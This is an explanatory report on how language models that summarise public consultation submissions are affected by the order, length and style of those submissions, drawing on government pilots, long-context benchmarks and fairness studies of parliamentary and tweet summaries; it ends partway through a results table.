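# How the position, length and style of submissions influence a language model that aggregates them

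## How a language model turns many submissions into one result

Public consultations, citizens' assemblies and surveys with open questions tend to produce more text than the people who commissioned them can read. Usually, a team of civil servants or contractors drew up a list of themes from a sample, read all the submissions, and counted how often each theme came up. Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have given part of that reading to large language models.

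A company might ask the public what rules its AI system should follow and get four hundred replies. Some people write one line, and a few send three pages with footnotes. A language model writes a two-page summary of the replies. The committee that sets the rules reads the summary and perhaps a dozen of the originals, so most replies reach it only through the model. This report calls each person's text a *submission*, and it calls the model, together with its prompts and the processing steps around it, the *aggregator*.

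If fifty submitters changed their minds, the summary should change too. It might also change because one submission came first, was longer than the others, or sounded as if a lawyer had written it, which is harder to defend. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay in Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck argues that automated synthesis is not neutral, because every act of compression determines what an institution sees. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2025) make the stronger claim that summarising is, at the limit, a decision procedure that turns many different inputs into a single output. They would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. A consultation summary is a borderline case, because on paper it decides nothing.

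### Three ways to arrange the work

*Flat summarisation* puts the question, the instructions and all the submissions, in some order, into one prompt, from which the model writes one summary. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, with groups of three to five people in the UK. In one case, the question was whether to lower speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits because of pollution, tyre dust and road deaths. The other two were broadly content with the current limits, though one wanted some of the lower ones cut further and better enforced. In the model's statement, current limits were appropriate, enforcement near schools should be stricter, and drivers should be educated about fuel efficiency and pollution. The statement included some of the dissenter's concerns but not the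 call for lower limits. With two against one that may be a fair result, but someone who reads only the statement can't tell that anyone disagreed.

*Hierarchical summarisation* first summarises each submission alone, then combines the summaries. A submission's position cannot matter at the first stage, because the model sees only one submission at a time, and capping the length of the summaries evens out much of the difference between a one-line submission and a three-page one. However, the second stage cannot recover anything the first leaves out. The AI company Imbue had this problem when it analysed public comments on AI accountability for a US agency, the NTIA. *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA's AI RFC* reports that Imbue first asked models to summarise the comments, but gave up because the summaries often hid important content. Position can also matter again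 at the second stage, because the summaries must be put in some order.

In the remaining arrangement, an *LLM judge* scores texts or picks the better of two. The model outputs numbers, labels or rankings, which are then combined with ordinary arithmetic. Imbue eventually used a similar method, in which GPT-4 processed each of 1,198 comments separately and answered fifteen yes/no questions about it, such as whether the commenter expressed concern about loss of privacy. Comparing texts in pairs requires more model calls than scoring them individually, because four hundred submissions make 79,800 pairs and each pair can be presented in two orders.

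Real systems mix these arrangements. Bakker and colleagues had a model draft sixteen candidate statements from all the participants' opinions, joined in one prompt. A second model, with only one participant's opinion in its prompt at a time, predicted how strongly that person would agree with each candidate. A formula then combined the predictions and selected the winner. In the main version, this formula was a plain average.

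### Government consultations

*Consult*, the official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, describes how the UK government's tool of the same name works. A model first labels every response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then extracts topics from batches of responses grouped by that label, merges the lists from the different batches into one, and rewords the topics neutrally. Finally, the model goes back to each response and marks which topics it touches on, and the counts come from these judgments.

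The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a trial of Consult on a live consultation about disability benefits. Policy staff could add, edit or remove themes before counting began. 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The evaluation measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra themes. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

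That comparison somewhat favours Consult, because every reviewer started from the themes it had already ticked. A reviewer who leaves them alone agrees with Consult perfectly, while two reviewers who each make a few different changes agree less with each other than with Consult. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if Consult were no better than a person. In an earlier and much smaller test reported by DSIT, two policy advisers labelled responses themselves, and a senior colleague's answers served as the standard. The model matched the senior colleague on 62% of themes and the advisers on 70 to 73%. In the Incubator for AI's trial, agreement between Consult and reviewers on responses from an organised campaign was around 0.42 to 0.46 in the first round and 0.86 in the second. A jump that large suggests that the score depends a good deal on how the reviewing is done. Departments are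 being put on a waitlist before a full rollout planned for 2027, according to *Consult* (2026), a government notice of July 2026.

Canada went further in letting model output into the published text. In October 2025 its industry department, ISED, ran a consultation on the national AI strategy and received over 64,600 responses from about 11,300 participants. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), four language models helped sort the responses into themes, human reviewers checked the sorting at several stages, and the drafters of the final report paraphrased the pipeline's output or used it directly. ISED calls the result unbiased, but its chapter on the online consultation gives no count for any theme. It says only that "many" warned of a bubble and that concerns were "widespread". BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*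 found the method for extracting the takeaways unclear, and Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, remarked on how heavily the analysis relied on AI.

The largest body of material comes from the United States, where federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and answer the significant ones. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and they note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to support comment analysis. For provisions that an agency had modified, a model that compared the texts classified 10.8% of the matched comments as having their wording taken directly into the rule; for newly added provisions, the share was 26%. Human checkers confirmed 80% of the cases of direct uptake that they reviewed. The Federal Communications Commission alone accounts for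 30.6 million comments, many of them form letters from mass campaigns, so Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical texts before analysing them. Depending on the agency, about 27 to 87% of the resulting groups received an agency response.

### Exercises that set rules for AI

The best-known exercise of this kind, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), gave the model much less to do than its name might suggest. The researchers asked 1,002 US adults which principles an AI chatbot should follow. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements by others, or on all of them while there were fewer than 30, before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and entries that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, though they reworded entries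 instead where they could.

The team then used a formula to choose among the 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with each statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723, while one with 95% and 50% scores 0.475, well below it. Three researchers merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea would not gain weight from being submitted by several people, and the team reworded the remaining statements as instructions to a model. The team used a language model only after these steps, when they trained it on the finished list.

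The form of a statement could still affect the result here, because voters respond to wording and moderators deleted statements "too badly phrased to be understood". But every participant's vote counted equally, however well or much they wrote.

Later exercises at OpenAI began using models in the middle of the process. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four answers to each of a set of contested prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model looked for places where these rankings departed from the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and proposed changes. OpenAI tried giving it conversations in large batches and one at a time, and found that the proposals overlapped substantially. This is some evidence that the choice between the two matters little, though OpenAI warns that results can change with the underlying model. A researcher working from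 the same material noticed something the automated process had missed, which was that participants would want OpenAI's models to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff reviewed all proposals before adopting any.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) built on the same study. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. Model classifiers removed unclear, contradictory or irrelevant items, which left around 15,000 items on 986 prompts. A partly automated, partly human process then merged and pruned these to about four per prompt. The ratings stayed numeric throughout, so participants didn't need strong language to convey how much they cared. But how clearly they wrote a criterion did affect whether it was kept. Hitzig and colleagues add that the short list often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

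### Form and substance

The *substance* of a submission is its positions, reasons and facts. Its *form* is everything else, including its length and wording, where it appears in the prompt, and whether it addresses the model. An aggregator should respond to substance and ignore form, but this definition has several problems.

A three-page submission may make the same point six times, or it may give six reasons where other submissions give one, in which case a fair summary will draw on it more. A citation to a study can be decoration, but it can also be the most useful part of the document, and in US rulemaking a relevant citation to a statute may oblige the agency to reply. Spangher and colleagues found that about 30% of comments carry specialised content of this sort, so an aggregator that treated all of it as style would discard evidence.

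A submission's exact wording can be part of its substance. For example, a commenter may want a rule to say "must" where the draft says "should", and a paraphrase can lose that request. Tone can also be hard to classify as style or substance, since anger may reflect how much is at stake for the writer.

Form also tends to differ between groups of people. In the DOCKET data, legal and constitutional concerns dominate 67% of law firms' submissions and economic concerns dominate 63% of industry's, while individuals raise a wide range of concerns. These are differences of substance, but the groups also write in different registers, so an aggregator that favors legal prose would in practice favor law firms. A person with a chatbot can also copy the style of an experienced commenter far more easily than the content. When Spangher and colleagues had language models write comments on proposed rules,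 65 to 82% of the models' argumentative frames and style markers matched something in real comments on the same rule, compared with 18 to 30% of their claims.

### The invariance test

There is a direct way to find out whether an aggregator responds to form: change the form, leave the substance alone, and compare the results. Write *s* for the list of submissions, *A* for the aggregator and *f* for an edit that preserves substance, such as reordering the texts or padding one of them. Let *d* be a distance between two results. The influence of form is then

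$$I(f) = \text{average } d\big(A(s),\,A(f(s))\big) \;-\; \text{average } d\big(A(s),\,A'(s)\big)$$

where *A′(s)* is a second run on the unchanged input. The subtraction is there because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on identical material can differ. This is *rerun noise*, and without the correction it would pass for an effect of the edit. Noise of this kind is why Imbue put each question to GPT-4 at least three times and kept the most common answer.

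The distance and the edit in the formula both need to be chosen with care. The distance should measure changes that matter to a reader. Counting changed words would treat a harmless paraphrase as a shift. For theme counts, a sensible measure is how many places each theme moves in the frequency ranking. The Incubator for AI used this measure to compare Consult with its reviewers and found that themes moved half a place on average and three at most. For prose summaries, one can check which positions appear. The edit must preserve substance, and someone has to verify that by listing the positions, reasons and facts in both versions. Reordering is the cleanest edit because it changes no words.

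A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Ana, Ben and Chloe write about whether an AI system should answer medical questions. Ana says yes, with sources; Ben says no, it should refer people to a doctor; Chloe says yes, but only for adults. The summary has room for two positions. Over many runs, the aggregator reports these pairs:

| Input | Ana and Ben | Ana and Chloe | Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
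| Order Ana, Ben, Chloe | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Order Chloe, Ben, Ana | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Order Ana, Ben, Chloe, with Chloe's text padded | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The distance between two runs is 0 when they produce the same pair and 1 when they do not. Two runs on the original input match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so their average distance, the rerun noise, is 0.32. A run on the original order and a run on the reversed order match only when both produce Ana and Chloe, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their average distance is 0.96. The influence of order is the difference, 0.96 − 0.32 = 0.64. Reversing the order lowers Ana's chance of appearing in the summary from 100% to 20%, even though her submission is unchanged.

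Padding doubles Chloe's chance of appearing, from 20% to 40%, but its influence is small by the same measure. The average distance between the original and the padded version is 0.44, which leaves an influence of 0.12. An average over whole results can obscure a large gain for one person, so a good test also tracks who gains.

The example also shows that the formula can give a negative influence. Padding made the aggregator noisier, and two runs on the padded version differ with probability 0.48. If the padded text is treated as the original and trimming as the edit, the formula gives 0.44 − 0.48 = −0.04, even though trimming halves Chloe's chances. Subtracting the average of the two noise levels, here 0.40, fixes this. The influence is then 0.04 in both directions, and with this distance it is zero only if the edit leaves the probability of every result unchanged.

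None of the consultation exercises above included a full test of this kind. DSIT comes closest, saying that its evaluation studies found the themes Consult generates to be robust to grammar and spelling errors, but it gives no figure.

### Anonymity in voting theory

For reordering, the test has a counterpart in the theory of voting. A voting rule is *anonymous* if its result does not depend on who cast which ballot: shuffle the same ballots among the voters and the winner stays the same. In symbols, for a rule *F* and any permutation π of the *n* voters,

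$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n) = F(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)})$$

Lazar and Manuali observe that a language model used for aggregation plays the role of an aggregation rule in social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions. One requirement in that field is anonymity, which means that the result does not depend on who cast which ballot. Any rule that only counts ballots meets this requirement. In a prompt, however, a submission is identified only by its position, so a model whose output changes when the submissions are reordered violates anonymity, even if all names have been deleted. Because the output can also vary between runs of the same prompt, the fair requirement is that reordering should not change the probabilities of the possible results.

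The condition also helps identify which step of a mixed system violates it. In the procedure of Bakker and colleagues, the averaging of predicted agreement is anonymous because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. Any violation must occur earlier, when the model drafts candidates from the joined opinions. Work on *generative social choice* develops formal guarantees of representation for procedures that include such drafting steps.

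The effects of length and style have no counterpart in voting by ballot, because voters choose from a fixed set of marks and cannot make a mark more persuasive by writing more or writing better. Free text lets people say things that nobody thought to put on the ballot, but it also allows length and style to influence the result.

An aggregator that printed the same paragraph whatever people wrote would pass the invariance test, so a good aggregator must also change its result when the substance of the submissions changes. Bakker and colleagues checked for this by silently leaving some participants' opinions out of the prompt, and found that those participants were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement. An aggregator may also favour some positions however people express them. When Spangher and colleagues compared model-written comments with real ones, the comments from most of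 the models agreed most often with those of government commenters and least often with those of labour unions. Their experiment had the models write comments, so it does not show that the same models would give unions' views too little weight in a summary. If they did so whatever the order and length of the submissions, the invariance test would not detect it.

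## Why models use some parts of a long input more than others

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens in 2019, and several current models accept a million. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, puts the first Harry Potter novel at about 100,000 tokens. Four hundred consultation replies of 250 tokens each would be the same length, so they fit easily into one prompt, but the model may not use them all equally well.

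### Attention and the order of tokens

Most language models are *transformers*, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token gathers information from other tokens by a mechanism called *attention*. The layer computes a score $z_{ij}$ for how relevant token *j* is to token *i*, and turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(z_{ik})}$$

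The weights add up to one, so a token that draws more on one submission must draw less on the others. The sum stops at *i* because of the *causal mask*, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the first submission without any information from the others, but can use all of them when it processes the last.

This rule favours early text once there are several layers. Suppose the submissions of Ana, Ben and Chloe are one token each, in that order, and every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. After one layer, the last position holds an equal mix of the three submissions. In the second layer it again draws a third from each position, but Ben's position is now half Ana's text and half his own. Ana's share of the last position therefore rises to 61%, against 28% for Ben and 11% for Chloe. After a third layer,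 Ana's share is 79%.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every position approaches 100%, whatever the text is about. The formula above can make a weight very small but never zero, so some of the first token's content reaches every later position in every layer. The proof covers attention-only networks with a single set of attention weights per layer and limits on the size of the learned parameters.

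*Position encodings*, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens, work in the opposite direction. One type, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty of *m* from the attention score for every token of distance. The more common RoPE rotates the vectors used to compute the score, which under some conditions also favours nearby text, but less strongly. Wu and colleagues calculate that with the ALiBi penalty and *t* layers, a token is influenced most by text about $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens before it. With 24 layers and *m* = 0.1, that is 228 tokens. A stronger penalty moves this point closer to the token, and more layers move it back towards the start of the input.

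### Why the middle loses

Real transformers don't collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues call this gap between theory and observation an open problem. The gap arises because the simplified network leaves out the *residual connection*, which adds a layer's output to what a token already holds instead of replacing it. If each position in the three-token example keeps half of its old content in every layer and takes the other half from attention, then after two layers the last position holds 32% Ana, 24% Ben and 44% Chloe. Ben, in the middle, now has the smallest share.

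Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, turn this into a theory in which the causal mask favours early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings favour recent ones. In an infinitely deep network, the first token dominates if the weights that the layers give to attention rather than to the residual path have an infinite sum, but not if the sum is finite. They also measured how strongly each token influenced the next predicted word in ten trained models, the largest with 176 billion parameters. Their predictions differed from the measurements by 0.09 on average, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. Tokens at both ends of the input often had more influence than those in the middle. The main tests used passages of only 256 tokens, and they leave open how this influence relates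 to failures at actual tasks.

The U-shape can appear before any training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derives it for networks with random weights and finds it in an untrained 24-layer model, with or without RoPE. After training, the same model kept the overall U-shape, but it also showed spikes at the boundaries between documents and a smaller U-shape within each document. If larger models behave the same way, the middle paragraphs of a long submission would have less influence than its beginning and end. Chowdhury does not claim that influence in this sense equals accuracy, or that training cannot overcome the pattern.

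Training data can also produce the pattern. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to look up an answer in a short list. Networks with position encodings became worst at the middle when the answer in the training examples was always at the start or end, but not when its position was random. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list began at its start, while models that had to recall the last few items favoured the end. Two versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks developed the U-shape. A larger Llama model trained on both recalled nearly everything, although it started from both ends. Models need similar recall to predict ordinary text, because news stories put the main facts first and the next word usually depends most on the sentence before it.

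A well-trained model may largely overcome the tendency these theories describe, and the theories may fit the newest designs poorly. Their proofs assume standard attention in every layer. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, has no position encodings, and that 69 of its 93 layers keep a running state of fixed size instead of using standard attention. They found that excess attention to the first token and uneven recall changed independently of each other, so a design that removes one may leave the other. But they trained models of only about a million parameters, so their results are weak evidence about large models.

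### Finding one passage

The problem became well known through *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 2,655 real questions from Google users. The researchers gave the models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each question. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were on related topics. The researchers then varied the position of the passage with the answer.

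With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it scored 56.1%, which is higher than its score with the right passage in tenth place. Position mattered much less for Claude-1.3, which scored between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the right passage was. Liu and colleagues also shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random. The models still did better when the right passage was near the start or end, so they were not simply treating the list as ranked search results.

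A later test, *Counting-Stars* (2024), in which models collect several scattered numbers from a long text, did not clearly confirm the dip, because failures were not concentrated in the middle. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), more training on long texts substantially reduced the weakness in the middle for the model Hunyuan-A13B.

When the task is only to retrieve text, the best current models do almost equally well wherever the text appears in a long input. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long conversation contains eight identical requests, and the model must return the reply to a particular one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

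Position still matters when the model has to reason about a passage as well as find it. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school mathematics problems placed in the middle or at the end of a long text, with 50 problems per condition. When the surrounding text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% at the end of a 64,000-token input and 8% in the middle. Three of the four newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, changed by four points or less. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle than at the end.

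The errors suggest that the models often confused similar texts. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Consultation replies also resemble each other, because hundreds of people are answering the same question. The comparison is limited, though, because an aggregator doesn't usually have to single out one reply and ignore its neighbours.

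### Counting across all passages

A model can ignore everything else when it is looking for one passage, but to report what a group of people think, it has to classify every submission and combine the results. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) observes that there are no distractors in aggregation. The same is true of a consultation, where no reply is filler.

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this second ability. Its synthetic part uses short texts that people had already labelled, such as text messages marked as spam or not spam and app reviews marked as positive or negative. To build each input, the researchers chose a new mix of labels, drew texts to match it, attached a date and a user number to each text, and left out the labels. Because the mix is new, a model can't answer from general knowledge of how common spam is. The researchers also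 removed texts that two weaker models both misclassified, so that each remaining text is easy to classify by itself.

The questions come in three types. Counting questions ask, for example, which label is most common or how many texts have a given label. User questions restrict the count to certain people, and timeline questions ask how the mix of labels differs before and after a date. There are 400 questions at each length. Most answers are marked right or wrong, but numerical answers earn partial credit of $0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$, where $y$ is the true count and $\hat{y}$ is the model's. An answer of 43 when the true count is 40 earns 0.42.

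Scores fall steeply with length. The last two models in this table are later additions to the 2025 results.

| Average score, out of 100 | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
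| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

The models that Bertsch and colleagues tested failed mainly at picking out the relevant items and adding them up, rather than at reading individual texts. When the researchers put the correct label next to every text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model.

The decline in scores overstates the problem for a consultation in two ways. Partial credit depends on the absolute error, so a count that is 5% too high earns 0.56 when the true count is 40 and almost nothing when it is 400, though a department could accept either error. Some points were also lost to missing answers, which an official would notice, unlike a wrong count. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit before answering in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions.

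Sandlund's October 2026 paper tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on both abilities. RULER, the benchmark in the first row, consists mostly of retrieval tasks. The last row shows the score expected from guessing on Oolong.

| Score, out of 1 | 10K tokens | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on RULER | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 on Oolong | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
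| Guessing on Oolong | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The retrieval score stays flat as the input becomes 32 times as long, while the aggregation score falls by a third. Each Oolong figure is based on only 30 questions, so chance could easily move it by nine points. The small rise at 160,000 tokens is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between the two rows is much too wide to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 is several releases old, and the newest models may do better.

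Splitting up the work does not automatically solve the problem. Sandlund trained a much smaller model to divide a long document among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens, and to merge their results. On documents of 40,000 tokens or more, it did about as well as GPT-5.4, but still scored only between 0.46 and 0.56. The copies misclassified some items, and merging added more errors.

An aggregator that works as an agent, using tools to search through submissions, can also fail by leaving some of them unread. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents tasks such as collecting all of a student's exam dates from course pages and emails. GPT-5.2 completed 72% of the tasks when the material came to 8,000 tokens and 21% when it came to 256,000. As the material grew beyond 96,000 tokens, the amount that most models read stopped increasing. In a consultation, an agent that behaved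 like this would report only on the replies it happened to open.

### What this means for a consultation

If a department put its 400 replies into one prompt of about 100,000 tokens, a model like GPT-5.4 could probably find the one reply that mentions a particular hospital, wherever it appeared in the prompt. The same model could write that most respondents support a proposal when only 40% do. An official who checked the summary's quotations would find them accurate but still wouldn't know whether "most" was true. The Canadian report on AI strategy relies on this kind of judgment about how common a view is when it uses the words "many" and "widespread".

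Bertsch and colleagues point out that a program could avoid much of the difficulty in their synthetic tasks by having a model label each text separately and then counting the labels in code. Imbue's analysis of the NTIA comments and Consult both work roughly this way. Their counts can still be wrong if the model mislabels replies, but the model doesn't have to keep a tally of hundreds of items.

Oolong varies the length of the input but does not track the positions of miscounted items, so its results can't show whether a model drops replies at random or from the middle. Dropping replies at random makes the totals unreliable but doesn't systematically disadvantage any group of submitters, whereas dropping those in the middle makes a submitter's influence depend on their place in the prompt.

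## The order of voices in a summary

To learn whether a model drops contributions at random or by position, researchers have to trace each one into the summary. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) did this for European Parliament debates in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, and found that most models represented speakers from the middle of a debate poorly. Tests on tweets, news articles and survey comments had more mixed results, and the test with the most contributions per summary found no consistent order effect.

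### Speeches in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues took 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, about 25 per debate. They chose those years because they wanted every debate both in English and in the original languages, and the Parliament later stopped translating its transcripts. Five models summarised both versions of each debate in four ways, which produced 2,000 summaries.

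One method was flat summarisation, and a variant of it added the instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". In the one-level hierarchical method, the model first reduced each speech to a form with fixed fields (headline, issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations), then wrote the summary from these forms. In the two-level method, the model used the forms to write four texts covering all the speeches, one each on the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and then wrote the final summary from those texts.

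Common measures of summary quality miss much of what matters to a speaker. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts word by word, gives a faithful summary 0.79 and still gives 0.72 to one that swaps John's and Paul's opinions.

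The researchers therefore had a separate model, Qwen3, reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and used BERTScore to compare the reconstruction with the original speech. They call this measure *fidelity*. The faithful summary averages 0.77 and the swapped one 0.50, and a speaker whom the summary never mentions gets 0. Three human annotators checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and approved 96% of them. Rewording still lowers the score. A legitimate paraphrase of the doughnut debate scores 0.56, barely above the 0.51 for a summary that omits Ringo, so fidelity is more useful for comparing speakers than as an absolute grade.

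For each model, the researchers then fitted a curve with a beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1. Write *x* for a speech's place in the debate, from almost 0 for the first speech to 1 for the last, and *m* for its expected fidelity. For Claude Sonnet 4 under flat summarisation, the curve is

$$\text{logit}(m) = \ln\frac{m}{1-m} = -0.174 - 4.410x + 3.311x^2$$

The squared term allows the curve to fall and then rise. A logit *L* converts to *m* by the formula $m = 1/(1+e^{-L})$. At the start of the debate, *L* is −0.174 and *m* is 0.46. Halfway through, *L* is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, so *m* is 0.17. It reaches its lowest point, 0.16, two-thirds of the way through and is 0.22 at the end.

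The regression also has terms for each method, which shift and bend the curve. For Sonnet 4 with two-level summarisation they add −0.319 + 2.637*x* − 2.012*x*², and the curve becomes −0.493 − 1.773*x* + 1.299*x*². The same calculation gives these values for all five models:

| Predicted fidelity | Flat: start | Middle | End | Two-level: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
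| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two Claude models favor early speakers (primacy). Phi-4 and Gemma 3, both small open models, favor late speakers (recency) and leave out many of those in the middle. GPT-5's curve is much flatter. It declines slightly over the debate but has no clear dip in the middle, because its squared term is too small to distinguish from zero.

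The instruction to give equal attention did not significantly change the shape of the curve for any model. With GPT-5, it lowered predicted fidelity from 0.50 to 0.32 at the start and from 0.40 to 0.24 at the end, possibly because a short summary that covers 25 people equally has room for only a few words about each.

With two-level summarisation, fidelity depended less on speaking order for all five models. With Sonnet 4, later speakers gained partly at the expense of the first ones, but average fidelity over the whole debate rose from about 0.23 to 0.28. With Haiku 4.5, the average barely changed, so the method mostly shifted attention from early speakers to later ones. *MODS* (2025) also reports that a summariser covers perspectives better when it queries each document separately than when all the documents share a prompt.

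Cunningham and colleagues write that hierarchical summarisation reduces the bias across all models, but their coefficients support this only for the two-level version. The one-level version made no significant difference to the order effect in either Claude model, and it made recency much worse in the two small models. With Phi-4, it raises the predicted fidelity of the last speaker from 0.19 to 0.55, while the middle stays at 0.08. A fitted curve of this kind is least reliable at its ends, so the exact figure is unreliable, but both terms that produce it are statistically significant. In the second stage of the one-level version, the model still receives about 25 summaries in one prompt, in the order of the debate.

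The study kept the speeches in the order in which members gave them, a weakness that affects all these numbers. Debates on legislation in the European Parliament usually open with the rapporteur, the member responsible for the report being debated, followed by speakers for the political groups. A careful human summariser would probably give these people more space as well, so some of Sonnet 4's primacy may be a reasonable response to content. Content can't explain all of it, because Phi-4 summarised the same speeches and didn't favour the opening ones. The effects of position and content can only be separated by testing the same speeches in different orders.

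### Language and party

Cunningham and colleagues added terms to the same regression to test whether a speaker's language or party made a difference. They sorted the languages by the number of Wikipedia articles in each, as a rough guide to how much text in that language the models had seen in training. Speakers of languages with fewer articles had lower fidelity, but this effect was consistently smaller than that of speaking order. With the two Claude models, speakers of any language other than English were at a disadvantage, and hierarchical summarisation mostly did not help them.

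The researchers had expected official English translations to remove the penalty, but it remained. One explanation is that the Parliament often translated through a third language and lost information. Another is that, even for the translated debates, the researchers compared the reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual model that may handle rarer languages less well. They acknowledge this limit and also had few speeches in those languages, so the size of the language effect is much less certain than that of the order effect.

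The Claude models' summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties with higher fidelity. The researchers split the fidelity score into precision, which falls when a summary attributes to speakers things they did not say, and recall, which falls when it leaves out things they did say. The gap was mainly in recall, so the summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers said, with less evidence that they distorted what other speakers said.

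With Phi-4, the party gap became visible only after hierarchical summarisation had reduced the order effect. Under flat summarisation, the model omitted so many speakers because of when they spoke that there was little left to compare. An organisation that fixes the order problem in its own system should test again afterwards, because the fix may reveal a political problem.

### Reordering the same texts

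An earlier study, *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024), did vary the order of the texts. It used 25 sets of 90 tweets. Each set covered one topic and contained 30 tweets in each of three varieties of English, which the dataset labels White-aligned, African-American and Hispanic-aligned. Seven models summarised each set in five sentences, once with the tweets in mixed order and three times with them grouped by dialect, with a different dialect first each time.

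The researchers measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets. Their *fairness gap* is the difference between the highest and lowest similarity scores, and a fair summary should have a gap near zero.

| Fairness gap | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
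| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
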